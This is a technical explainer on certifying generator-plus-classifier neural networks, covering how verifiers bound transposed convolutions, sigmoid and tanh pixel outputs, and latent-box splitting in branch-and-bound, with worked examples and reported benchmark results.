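Take two inputs, x₀ and x₁, the kernel (1, 2, −1) and stride 2. ONNX's *ConvTranspose*, the definition of this layer in a widely used file format for neural networks, gives the output length. Without padding or other adjustments it is the stride times one less than the number of inputs, plus the kernel length, so here it is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The layer multiplies the input by this matrix:

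```
 1    0
 2    0
-1    1
 0    2
 0   -1
```

Each column is a copy of the kernel, and the second copy starts two rows lower. The two copies overlap in the middle row, so y₂ = −x₀ + x₁.

Backward substitution has to multiply a row of coefficients (a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) by this matrix. The result is

(a₀ + 2a₁ − a₂, a₂ + 2a₃ − a₄).

The same three weights slide over the coefficients two places at a time, which is an ordinary convolution with stride 2. A verifier can therefore run the backward pass of a transposed convolution with the software it already uses for convolutions. Intel's guide to its neural-network library describes the converse, that a transposed convolution performs the computation that gives the gradient of an ordinary convolution.

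This step is exact. Suppose the next layer computes y₀ + y₂ + y₄, and x₀ and x₁ each lie between −1 and 1. The coefficients (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) on y become (0, 0) on x, so the verifier finds that the sum is always zero. Interval propagation gives y₀ and y₄ a half-width of 1 and y₂ a half-width of 2, so it bounds the sum only by ±4.

However, the layer passes on errors from earlier ReLUs and mixes them. If the relaxation leaves x₀ and x₁ each uncertain by e, the overlap leaves y₂ uncertain by 2e. Real decoders mix far more values. The face-sized generator described above uses 4 × 4 kernels with stride 2, so each value in the final picture depends on 2 × 2 positions in all 64 feature maps, or 256 neurons. Those neurons together depend on as many as 1,152 neurons in the previous layer. Almost any of these neurons can be unstable.

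Growing feature maps also increase memory use. Each of the 65,536 neurons in that generator's largest hidden layer needs a lower and an upper limit, and each limit needs its own row of coefficients. At the previous layer, the full rows for one of the two limits would have more than two billion entries, which take 8.6 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Most entries are zero because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. As Le and colleagues note, α-CROWN stores only the patches, which cuts the memory for this layer to about 134 megabytes. The saving shrinks as the rows move back through earlier layers, because the patches cover more of each smaller feature map until they cover all of it.

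Batch normalisation, which follows the first four transposed convolutions in that generator, adds no relaxation error either. During training it rescales each feature map using the mean and variance of the current batch, but afterwards it uses fixed values. A layer v = Wx + d followed by

γ(v − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

is then just another affine layer, where μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The verifier multiplies W by γ/√(σ² + ε), adjusts the constant, and drops the normalisation. This folding is exact, but the multiplier can be large. If a feature map has a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ is 1, normalisation magnifies its values tenfold, together with any error the relaxation has already added.

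### Replacing the layer

Le and colleagues nevertheless removed the transposed convolutions from the decoder in their study of images sent by radio, on the grounds that α-CROWN does not support the layer natively. However, the May 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues lists two-dimensional transposed convolution among the operations supported by α,β-CROWN, the verifier that grew out of α-CROWN. *Supported Architectures & Layers*, the documentation for another verifier, NNV, covers it too. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* by Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) had already used α,β-CROWN on image generators joined to controllers, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark that joins a generator to a network that estimates distance. The decoder's parametric ReLUs may have been an obstacle,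 since the tutorial's partial list of operations does not include them.

The replacement copies each input value s times, which is nearest-neighbour upsampling, and then applies an ordinary convolution. Le and colleagues prove that this combination always equals some transposed convolution. With stride 2 and a convolution kernel (v₀, v₁), the equivalent transposed kernel is (v₀, v₀ + v₁, v₁). The middle weight must be the sum of the outer two, so the replacement can't reproduce the kernel (1, 2, −1) from the example above. In general, one therefore can't convert a trained decoder this way and has to train a new one.

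In the paper's tests, the new decoders were about as good. The tests used decoders of three sizes, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs, and measured image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score in decibels. The ratio rose by 0.05 dB for the smallest decoder and fell by 0.35 and 0.28 dB for the other two. A loss of 0.35 dB means about 8% more mean squared error. Replacing the parametric ReLUs with plain ones lowered the ratio much more, by between 1.78 and 2.22 dB.

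Replacing transposed convolutions with layers that resize and then convolve may make other generators harder to train. *Physics-Constrained Generative Adversarial Networks for 3D Turbulence* (2022) reports that a GAN generator failed to learn when it used only resize-and-convolve layers, but worked when the first few layers stayed transposed convolutions. Because both kinds of layer are linear, the replacement does not tighten the relaxation by itself. It only allows the decoder to run in software that lacks transposed convolutions.

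### Retraining a decoder to make it easier to bound

Le and colleagues tightened their bounds by changing the training. They wanted to guarantee that noise on the radio link can't spoil the picture too badly, so they bounded the mean absolute error, the average difference in brightness between the original and the reconstruction. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the error can't exceed 1 and a bound above 1 is uninformative.

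With ordinary training, the bounds got worse as the decoders got larger. When the signal was a thousand times as strong as the noise (a ratio of 30 dB), the certified error was 0.10 for the smallest decoder and 0.19 for the medium one. For the largest, it stayed above 1 at every noise level tested. Le and colleagues attribute this to the number of inputs. The largest decoder receives 256 complex numbers, or 512 real ones, each with its own noise. A typical learned perturbation set has only a handful of latent coordinates, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

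To remedy this, they penalised the decoder's Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never moves more than K times as far as the input. Finding the smallest such K is hard, but multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid one. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, twofold upsampling in both directions has a constant of 2, and a sigmoid has a constant of ¼, its steepest slope. They added a small multiple of (Kr)² to the usual reconstruction error, where r is the radius of the noise region. They started with a decoder trained without this penalty and trained it for 20 more passes through the data.

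For the largest decoder, K fell from 215.6 to 25.5. Its certified error, which had been above 1 at every noise level, fell to 0.85 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and 0.08 at 30 dB. However, its image quality dropped by 2.01 dB, which means almost 60% more mean squared error. The smallest decoder lost 0.72 dB of image quality. Its certified error fell from 1.23 to 0.53 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB but did not improve at 30 dB, where it was already about 0.10.

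Bound propagation gave a bound of 0.08 on the decoder's whole error, which the constant K alone would not have given. If the noise limits are three standard deviations, K = 25.5 guarantees only that noise at 30 dB adds at most about 0.7 to the error. The penalty seems to help mainly by keeping the weights small, so that later layers magnify the relaxation errors less. It also makes the decoder itself less sensitive, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

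The other improvement came from encoding the receiver's channel error as one shared rotation, described by two numbers. If each complex number s gets its own intervals instead, their half-widths must grow by 2 sin(δ/2)·|s|, where δ is the largest possible angle of rotation. At 10 degrees, this increase is 17% of |s|, and it applies to 512 separate intervals in the largest decoder. Both encodings give the random noise separate intervals because it is independent.

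For the smallest decoder at 20 dB, the certified error was about 0.32 with no rotation. At 10 degrees it rose to 0.52 with separate intervals but only to 0.33 with the shared rotation. Over all noise levels and angles, the median bound for the largest decoder fell from 0.46 to 0.27.

Le and colleagues sent ten images over a real radio link, 30 times each. The worst error was 0.082, and the largest final bound was 0.128. Each image's worst error was between 38% and 65% of its bound, so if those transmissions stayed within the modelled noise and rotation, the bounds were at most about 2.6 times the true worst case. That looseness is modest for a decoder that was impossible to certify before retraining.

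The study bounds a decoder without a classifier. An average error of 0.08 would still allow about 245 of the 3,072 brightness values to be wrong by the full range from black to white, which could easily change a classifier's answer.

Using the same training for a generator that defines a learned perturbation set also creates a problem. Le and colleagues want to protect the decoder itself, so making it less sensitive is an improvement. A generator in a specification must instead reproduce the changes that occur in the world. If training halves its response to every latent coordinate, the same latent box yields image changes half as large, and the bound may be tighter only because the requirement is weaker. Anyone who retrains a generator this way would need to remeasure its approximation error on real changed images and choose a new δ before comparing certificates.

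## How are sigmoid and tanh outputs bounded?

A pixel's brightness has a minimum and a maximum, but the last weighted sum in a generator can be any number. Most image generators therefore pass each pixel's sum through a function that maps it into the permitted range, usually the sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), for values between 0 and 1, or tanh for values between −1 and 1. Both functions have a nonzero slope everywhere, whereas clipping the sum would give clipped pixels a zero gradient, so training would get no signal from them. Tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, tanh(a) = 2σ(2a) − 1, so any bound for one gives a bound for the other.

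This puts one smooth nonlinearity per pixel value in the middle of the composed network, or 784 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 3,072 for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. In the digit networks of Wu and colleagues, which use ReLUs everywhere else, sigmoids make up 57% to 75% of all nonlinear neurons. A verifier can often skip a sigmoid at the end of a classifier, since it preserves the order of the scores, but it has to bound the pixel sigmoids because the classifier adds many pixels together. Since a sigmoid is never exactly linear, every pixel that can change needs a relaxation.

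### Tangents and chords

Wu and colleagues call a function S-shaped if it is bounded, twice differentiable, and never decreasing, and has exactly one inflection point η, where the second derivative is zero and changes sign. For sigmoid and tanh, η = 0. An S-shaped function must bend upward (be convex) to the left of η and downward (be concave) to the right, because if it bent downward to the left, it would fall without limit as its input decreased.

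Suppose backward substitution through the decoder has shown that a pixel's input lies between l and u. The verifier now needs one line below the curve and one above it on that range. It can build them from tangents, which touch the curve at one point, and chords, which join two points on it. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the two easy cases:

- If u ≤ η, the curve is convex on the whole range. The chord between the end points lies above it, and every tangent lies below it.
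- If l ≥ η, the curve is concave. The chord lies below it, and every tangent lies above it.

The tangent point can be chosen freely. CROWN uses the midpoint of the range, which keeps the line close to the whole curve. DeepPoly uses the end where the curve is flatter, which makes the line exact there.

If the range crosses the inflection point η, the chord usually cuts through the curve, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. DeepPoly then uses the slope m = min(f′(l), f′(u)). The slope of an S-shaped function rises up to η and falls after it, so its smallest value on the range is at one of the two ends. The curve's slope is therefore at least m throughout the range, which means the line f(l) + m(x − l) stays on or below the curve. For the same reason, the line f(u) + m(x − u) stays on or above it.

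DeepPoly's lines are always sound, but they can be needlessly loose on a lopsided range. From −4 to 1, the sigmoid's chord stays above the curve even though the range crosses zero, so the chord is a valid upper bound. At −4, the chord equals the sigmoid's true value of 0.018, while DeepPoly's upper line is at 0.643.

Recent systems still bound each neuron with two lines. *Certified but Private* (2026), which produces zero-knowledge proofs of network guarantees, computes these lines for each S-shaped neuron and passes them to CROWN.

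### The range from −2 to 2

A sigmoid whose input lies between −2 and 2 has values of 0.119 and 0.881 at the ends, and its slope is 0.105 at both. DeepPoly's lower line starts at (−2, 0.119) with slope 0.105, so at 0 it reaches 0.119 + 2 × 0.105 = 0.329, while the sigmoid's true value there is 0.5. The upper line passes through 0.671 at 0. The two lines are parallel, so the vertical distance between them is 0.342 across the whole range.

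CROWN builds its upper line differently. As Zhang and colleagues describe, it starts at the left end of the curve and touches the curve again at a point d on the concave side, where

(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d).

If d is greater than u, the chord is used as the upper line instead. For the range from −2 to 2, d is about 0.92 and the slope is 0.204. The upper line is 0.527 at 0 and its mirror image, the lower line, is 0.473 there, so the lines are only 0.055 apart.

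In exchange for this closeness, CROWN's bounds are looser at the ends of the input range. At an input of −2, its lower line is at 0.065, although the pixel is never darker than 0.119. DeepPoly's lower line is at exactly 0.119 there.

### Wide ranges and saturated pixels

The vertical distance between the two lines grows quickly with the width of the input range:

| Input range | DeepPoly | CROWN |
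|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.342 | 0.055 |
| −4 to 4 | 0.823 | 0.199 |
| −8 to 8 | 0.994 | 0.412 |

When the range is narrow, doubling it makes the distance about seven times as large. On the widest range, DeepPoly's lines have a slope of only 0.0003. They bound the pixel between 0 and 1 but give almost no information about how it depends on the latent vector, so they are hardly better than the pixel box of the two-stage method. CROWN's lines keep a useful slope, but the upper one reaches 1.41 at the right end, although a sigmoid's output is always below 1.

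Small errors also add up over an image. Suppose each of 784 pixels enters the margin with a coefficient of 0.01 and has an input range from −2 to 2. Where all the inputs are 0, the relaxation error lowers the bound on the margin by 1.3 with DeepPoly's lines and by 0.2 with CROWN's.

Linear bounds on the sigmoid are very tight for a saturated pixel, whose input lies far from zero. Between 6 and 10, the sigmoid rises only from 0.9975 to 0.99995. This interval is as wide as the one from −2 to 2, but even two horizontal lines that bound the sigmoid across it would be less than 0.0025 apart. The black background of a handwritten digit should therefore be easy to bound tightly, while a photograph in middle tones has few saturated pixels.

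Loose decoder bounds can spoil this advantage. Suppose a pixel's true input range is 4 to 6, so its brightness stays between 0.982 and 0.998, but errors in the decoder's ReLU layers widen the computed range to −3 to 13. DeepPoly's lower line is then almost flat at 0.047, and CROWN's passes through about 0.52 at an input of 5, where the true brightness is 0.993. The verifier therefore can't rule out half brightness for a pixel that is always nearly white.

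### The closest lines are not always the best

A small distance between the lines doesn't guarantee a good bound on the margin, even though the table seems to favour CROWN. Let z lie between −2 and 2, let a single pixel be x = σ(z), and let the margin be x − 0.1. The true minimum is 0.019, at z = −2. DeepPoly's lower line gives exactly this value, while CROWN's gives 0.065 − 0.1 = −0.035, which fails to prove that the margin is positive.

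Suppose two pixels are x₁ = σ(z) and x₂ = σ(−z), and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.8. As one pixel brightens, the other darkens by the same amount, so the sum is always 1 and the margin is always 0.2. When the verifier adds the two lower bounding lines, z cancels, leaving twice the line's height at z = 0. CROWN's lines give a lower bound of 0.945 − 0.8 = 0.145, which proves the property, while DeepPoly's give 0.658 − 0.8 = −0.142, which does not.

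As with ReLU slopes, the best line depends on where the margin is smallest. It also depends on how the later layers combine the pixels.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), a different group from CROWN's, make the same point in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*. Their example is a network of two sigmoids, each with an input range from −2 to 2. The lines that enclose the smallest area give a lower bound of −0.079 on the margin. Tangents at the end points give 0.177, and lines found by a search over both neurons give 0.307. They also compared three verifiers that choose lines by different rules on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet certified the largest average radius on 13 of them and DeepCert on the other seven, though the differences were often tiny.

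Their own rule compares the slope at each end of the range with the slope k of the chord. If the slope is below k at both ends, the rule uses the tangent at l as the lower line and the tangent at u as the upper line. Otherwise, the chord is a valid bound on one side, and the rule uses an end-point tangent on the other. The resulting lines match DeepPoly's on the range from −2 to 2. On asymmetric ranges they are never looser than DeepPoly's, and they never overstate the range of the neuron's output.

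This rule is provably tightest only when every weight after the first layer is non-negative and the first-layer weights attached to any one input share a sign. All neurons then reach their minimum at the same corner of the input region, where the end-point lines are exact. For networks with one hidden layer and weights of any sign, a separate gradient search finds the tightest lines.

A composed network meets neither condition, because it has several hidden layers and a classifier normally gives some pixels positive weights and others negative ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks with weights of both signs. On 11 convolutional classifiers, they obtained larger radii than all three competing methods, by up to 35% over the best of them. On nine fully connected classifiers, their radii were about 10% smaller than those of VeriNet and DeepCert.

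### Tuning the tangent point

Since no fixed rule wins everywhere, the verifier can adjust the lines by gradient ascent on the final bound, as α-CROWN does with the slopes of ReLUs. The difficulty is to keep each line sound while its slope changes. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, pick any slope m and then shift the line until it just touches the curve. For a lower line the offset is

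b = min over [l, u] of (f(x) − m·x).

The minimum of f(x) − mx lies at an end of the range or at a point where f′(x) = m. For the sigmoid, σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so those points have a closed form, given by σ(x) = ½ ± √(¼ − m). With m = 0.15 and the range from −2 to 2, they are x = ±1.49. Of the four candidates, x = −1.49 gives the smallest value, 0.407, so the lower line is 0.407 + 0.15x.

Every slope gives a sound line, but Kern and colleagues prove that slopes outside a certain interval only produce lines that another line improves on. The interval comes from the lower edge of the convex hull of the curve. In this example it runs from 0.105 to 0.204. The slopes of DeepPoly's and CROWN's lines are the endpoints, and tuning searches between them.

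The method, called SLiR, was tested on two digit classifiers with six layers of 500 neurons, one with sigmoids and one with tanh, using 100 images and a pixel ball of radius 8/255. Before tuning, α-CROWN certified 27 images on the sigmoid network and 10 on the tanh network. After 20 gradient steps per bound, it certified 33 and 20. SLiR with the closed form certified 29 and 16 before tuning and 33 and 21 after. Tuning therefore mattered much more than the choice of method, but it raised α-CROWN's total time on the sigmoid network from 16 seconds to 53 minutes on four processor cores. These classifiers have sigmoids or tanh in every hidden layer and no generator in front, so the gain from tuning may differ for a single layer of pixel sigmoids.

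SLiR's main advantage is generality, since other methods need a new case analysis for each function. For instance, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also bounds the sigmoid's derivative, which has inflection points at about ±1.32 and needs its own cases. α-CROWN already handles sigmoid and tanh outputs, so SLiR offers little for them beyond slightly better starting lines. Ladner and colleagues list sigmoid and tanh among the functions that α,β-CROWN supports.

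### Bounding several pixels together

Even perfectly tuned lines bound each pixel separately. In the example with x₁ = σ(z) and x₂ = σ(−z), the best pair of lower lines gives only x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.945. A relaxation that covers both neurons together can include the exact constraint x₁ + x₂ = 1.

PRIMA applies this idea to small groups of activation functions. It computes a convex region that contains the joint inputs and outputs of a group, and passes the resulting constraints to a solver. Wu and colleagues describe it as more precise in practice than DeepPoly and CROWN. It is also slow, taking between 100 and 200 seconds per certified image with 16 threads on four sigmoid classifiers.

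With a generator, it is hard to choose which pixels to group. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels and 80 million triples, so a verifier can cover only a small fraction of them. Neighbouring pixels that depend on the same decoder neurons seem to be good candidates, though the classifier may combine distant pixels.

Results from the 2021 verification competition, which Wu and colleagues reproduce, suggest that joint relaxation does not clearly outperform tuned lines. On 35 tasks with a sigmoid classifier, α,β-CROWN proved 29 in an average of 13 seconds. ERAN, the tool that contains DeepPoly and PRIMA, proved 19 in an average of 146 seconds. The tools also differed in many other ways, including their search methods, so these results don't isolate the effect of the relaxations. The two ideas are also hard to combine. Kern and colleagues note that a 2025 method by Ma, Wang and Bai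 builds convex hulls over several neurons but does not support tuning the slopes.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends its incompleteness results from ReLU to sigmoid and tanh, showing that for some networks, even a convex relaxation of an entire layer at a time cannot give exact bounds. The grey image in the earlier two-pixel example illustrates this limit.

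### Replacing the curve with straight pieces

One can also avoid the problem by removing the curve. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier work on verifying generators assumed piecewise-linear networks, which let it use existing ReLU verifiers. A common substitute for the sigmoid is the hard sigmoid, which Kern and colleagues define as 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and x/6 + ½ in between. Two ReLUs reproduce it exactly:

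max(0, x/6 + ½) − max(0, x/6 − ½).

A pixel whose input stays between −2 and 2 then needs no relaxation, and branch and bound can handle the remaining pixels exactly by splitting their input ranges at the corners.

But the new generator produces different images. The hard sigmoid differs from the sigmoid by up to 0.069, or about 18 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. For tanh, *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) gives a cruder three-piece version that equals x between −1 and 1 and is constant outside. It differs from tanh by up to 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 30 grey levels. A proof for the new generator does not guarantee anything about the original, since the classifier may fail on an image that only the original can produce.

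That may not matter if the clamped generator becomes the specification, since the sigmoid version isn't inherently a truer description of fog. But someone would then have to remeasure the clamped generator's approximation error and probably retrain it, and clipped pixels might stop contributing gradients during training.

The verifier can instead keep the original generator and add an unknown error of up to 0.069 to each clamped pixel. This is sound, but it surrounds every generated image with a pixel ball whose radius is more than twice the 8/255 used in the digit tests above, which would undo much of the clamp's benefit.

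A better compromise is to enclose the sigmoid between piecewise-linear bounds, which fit the curve more closely than single lines and leave the generator unchanged. However, a solver must then consider which piece applies at each pixel. Wu and colleagues gave every sigmoid an upper and a lower bound with two segments each, then tried three. The third segment raised the average certified radius for only one of six pairs of digit generator and classifier, and lowered it for three. With hundreds of sigmoids, the extra cases used up the solver's time, which is a reason to add segments only where a failed proof shows they are needed.

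## When does splitting the latent box help?

A verifier can also keep its lines as they are and use input splitting, which divides the latent box into smaller boxes and bounds the margins on each one. If every margin is positive on every smaller box, the classifier is right on the whole latent box, because the smaller boxes cover it. Smaller boxes generally get tighter bounds, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of latent coordinates, so the method suits generators with short latent vectors.

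### Bound, search, cut, repeat

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of one branch-and-bound algorithm. For a latent box, the algorithm keeps a list of open boxes, which at first holds only the whole box:

1. Take a box from the list and compute a lower bound on every margin. If all the bounds are positive, discard the box.
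2. Otherwise, run the composed network on a few promising latent vectors from the box. If the classifier gets any decoded image wrong, stop, because the property is false.
3. If the search finds nothing, cut the box in two along one coordinate and put both halves on the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds.

A natural vector to try in the second step is the one where the bound is lowest. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) does this with zonotopes. It sets the noise symbols to the values that give the worst output and takes the matching input. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, this method found counterexamples for 647 properties within 50 rounds, while a standard one-step gradient attack found them for 257.

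In the one-latent example, the margin is 0.5h + 0.05 with h = max(0, z + 0.5), and the lower slope of 1 gave a bound of −0.2 over the range from −1 to 1. That bound occurs at z = −1, where the real margin is 0.05, so the search finds no counterexample. Keeping the slope at 1, the verifier cuts at 0:

- From 0 to 1, the ReLU is always active. The margin is exactly 0.5z + 0.3, which is at least 0.3, so the verifier discards this half.
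- From −1 to 0, the ReLU is still unstable. The lower line has not changed, and the bound is still −0.2.

It then cuts the left half at −0.5. From −1 to −0.5 the ReLU is always off and the margin is 0.05. From −0.5 to 0 the ReLU is always active and the margin, 0.5z + 0.3, is at least 0.05. The proof takes three boxes and five bound computations. The first cut did not improve the bound on the worst half, but the second completed the proof, so a bound that fails to improve is not a reason to stop cutting.

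Bounds that take less compute need more boxes. With interval bound propagation, repeatedly halving the latent box proves the same property with seven boxes, because the method needs boxes narrower than 0.1 just above z = −0.5.

If the smallest true margin is above zero, splitting the latent box finely enough will always give a proof, even with sigmoids in the network. If the classifier ties at one isolated latent vector, the property is false, but the verifier may keep splitting boxes around that vector without ever testing it.

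### Why a cut tightens every layer

Bunel and colleagues point out that tighter bounds on the input make it easy to tighten the bounds on every later layer. Narrower ranges reduce relaxation errors.

At its bend, an unstable ReLU is below its chord by at most a quarter of the width of its input range, so halving the range halves this limit. The gap disappears once the range no longer includes zero. For a smooth function, the distance between the curve and its chord is at most Kw²/8, where w is the width of the range and K is the largest absolute value of the second derivative on it, so halving the width divides this limit by four. For example, the sigmoid is at most 0.041 above its chord between 0 and 2. On the two halves of that range, the largest distances are 0.007 and 0.012.

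Cutting also removes errors that no choice of slope can remove, such as the grey image in the earlier two-pixel example. After a cut at z = 0, every ReLU in that example is stable on each half, and the bound is exactly 0.3.

Each cut narrows only one coordinate. If eight latent coordinates contribute equally to the input range of a neuron in the first layer, halving one coordinate's interval shrinks that range by a sixteenth. To halve the range in every box, the verifier must cut all eight coordinates, which makes 256 boxes.

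### The cost in boxes

Halving each of d coordinates k times splits the latent box into 2^(kd) smaller boxes. For k = 3, this is 4,096 boxes when d = 4 and about 16.8 million when d = 8. At a tenth of a second per box, roughly the speed Le and colleagues reached on their decoder, 4,096 boxes take about seven minutes and 16.8 million take about 19 days.

Graphics processors can reduce the time because the boxes are independent and can go through the network in batches, but a constant speed-up does not change the exponential growth. On the ACAS Xu benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Koller and colleagues cut their longest run from 40.1 seconds on an ordinary processor to 6.9 seconds on a graphics processor.

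This growth is also the main reason to split latent vectors rather than images. Katz and colleagues say it is why grid-based methods fail on an image-based controller. Halving the range of each of their controller's 128 pixels once would make about 3 × 10³⁸ boxes, while doing the same to the four inputs of their composed network makes 16.

The algorithm above is adaptive: it cuts only the boxes that fail, so it can need far fewer than 2^(kd). How many fewer depends on where the margin is small. Suppose there are eight coordinates, and the hardest places need three halvings of each:

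- If the only hard place is one corner of the latent box, each cut can free one half, and the proof may take just 25 boxes.
- If only two coordinates affect the margin and the verifier always cuts those two, it needs at most 64.
- If the margin is small along a slanted surface that spans the box, the verifier has to refine every small box the surface passes through. There are at least 8⁷ of these, or about 2.1 million.
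- If the margin is small everywhere compared with the error of the bounds, adaptive splitting saves nothing and needs all 16.8 million.

The last two cases become more likely as δ approaches the largest value for which the property holds, because the margin is then close to zero somewhere in the box.

### Which coordinate to cut

The simplest rule is to halve the widest side, as Bunel and colleagues do in their basic method. A latent box usually runs from −δ to δ in every coordinate, so its sides start out equal and the rule cuts the coordinates in turn, including those that hardly change the image.

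Sensitivity rules select coordinates that strongly affect the output. The survey *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes how the verifier ReluVal uses the gradient of the output with respect to each input. Linear relaxation gives a similar score with little extra computation. Its lower bound is A·c − |A|·r + b, so coordinate i lowers the bound by |Aᵢ|rᵢ, and the verifier can split the coordinate with the largest such value.

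However, splitting a coordinate that strongly affects the output may not tighten the bound. If the margin depends steeply but linearly on a coordinate, the relaxation already captures that dependence exactly. Koller and colleagues therefore choose which side of the box to split by measuring how fast the size of the output zonotope changes with the width of each side. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, this rule needed an average of 620 subproblems and 0.8 seconds, compared with 8,581 subproblems and 1.8 seconds for a rule based on the network's local gradient.

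A verifier can choose a cut by computing trial bounds for each option. In Bunel and colleagues' BaBSB method, the verifier halves the box along each coordinate in turn, estimates a lower bound for each half with one fast backward pass, and records the lower of the two estimates. It then makes the cut with the highest recorded value. Suppose cutting z₁ would give estimates of −0.3 and 0.5, and cutting z₂ would give −0.1 and −0.05. The rule picks z₂, although cutting z₁ would probably let the verifier discard one half at once. Bunel and colleagues mention the higher estimate or the product of the two as alternative criteria.

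Each splitting decision takes 2d trial bounds for a box with d coordinates. That is 16 for eight latent coordinates but 1,568 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, so trial bounds are much more practical for a latent box than for an image.

### Splitting on ReLU states

The verifier can instead split on the state of a ReLU, with one case where its input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. In the one-latent example, two cases are enough because this split falls exactly at the bend, z = −0.5. The margin is 0.05 in the inactive case and 0.5z + 0.3 in the active case. For the active case, the verifier must use the constraint z ≥ −0.5, because the formula falls to −0.2 over the whole latent box.

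β-CROWN, one of the algorithms in α,β-CROWN, does this by subtracting a multiple of the constraint:

m ≥ 0.5z + 0.3 − β(z + 0.5), with β ≥ 0.

In the active case, z + 0.5 is never negative, so the subtraction can only lower the right-hand side, and the bound stays sound. With β = 0.5, z cancels and the bound is 0.05.

For networks that take images as input, ReLU splitting is the usual choice. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes it as far more efficient than input splitting in high-dimensional input spaces, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* also describes it as scaling better. But the number of cases can grow exponentially, since U unstable ReLUs allow up to 2ᵁ combinations of states. Twenty-four unstable ReLUs allow up to 2²⁴ combinations, as many as the boxes produced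 by halving each of eight coordinates three times. Bunel and colleagues note that fixing a ReLU has little effect on the layers before it. Some combinations of ReLU states also contradict each other, so no input satisfies them, whereas every piece of a split input box contains inputs.

The standard advice doesn't carry over directly to a composed network, because the image is now a hidden layer. Its thousands of pixels no longer count against input splitting, and the decoder adds many ReLUs. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) argues that splitting the input can be more effective when a network has few inputs and the input set is large. A generator with two to four latent coordinates and a large latent box fits that description. With dozens of latent coordinates and a δ so small that only a few ReLUs are unstable, ReLU splitting seems better.

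Sigmoid pixels are another reason to cut the latent box, since fixing ReLUs does not straighten them. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that input splitting works with any activation function, including sigmoid and tanh. (Branching on a sigmoid's own input range is also possible.)

The two kinds of split can be mixed. Koller and colleagues do this in *Closing the Loop* (2026), where each subproblem is a part of the input set plus a list of ReLUs whose states are fixed. They score input coordinates and unstable ReLUs on the same scale and split whichever scores highest.

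### Discarding the part that is already proved

A bound that fails to prove the property on a whole box often still proves it on most of the box, but standard input splitting doesn't use this information. In the one-latent example, the bound 0.5z + 0.3 is positive wherever z is above −0.6, so the property is unproved only for z from −1 to −0.6. The ReLU is always off in that range, so computing a second bound there finishes the proof without splitting the box.

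Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, build this idea into α,β-CROWN. If the linear bound is A·z + b, the open region is the part of the box where A·z + b ≤ 0. Their "relaxed clipping" replaces that region by the smallest box around it. For a coordinate with Aᵢ > 0, the new upper limit is

−(b + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Aⱼcⱼ − |Aⱼ|rⱼ)) / Aᵢ,

unless the old limit is already lower. For Aᵢ < 0, the same expression gives a new lower limit. The formula sets all other coordinates to the values that leave zᵢ the most room.

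Suppose the bound is z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1, and both coordinates run from −1 to 1. The formula lowers the upper limit of z₁ to −0.5 and that of z₂ to 0, which leaves a new box with an eighth of the old area. The open region is a triangle with a sixteenth of the old area, so half of the new box is already proved. This proved fraction grows quickly with dimension. When a plane cuts one corner off an eight-dimensional box, the corner fills only 1/40,320 of the smallest box around it.

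"Complete clipping" avoids the waste by keeping the constraint itself. For each important neuron, it computes the lowest and highest values that the neuron's linear bounds allow within the open region, using a multiplier as in β-CROWN. With one constraint, sorting at most d candidate values gives the best multiplier exactly. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time and may end slightly short of the optimum. In a test on one ACAS Xu problem, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per call with an average error of 0.00085, while a commercial linear-programming solver took 2.5 seconds.

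Zhou and colleagues tested both forms on three sets of networks that verifiers commonly handle by input splitting. The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties that each version proved:

| Networks | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with a stability property | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
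| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Components of computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but it was the fastest version only for the controllers. There it cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each subproblem took longer. With clipping, the verifier proved 139 properties instead of 138 for collision avoidance, and the number didn't change for the other two.

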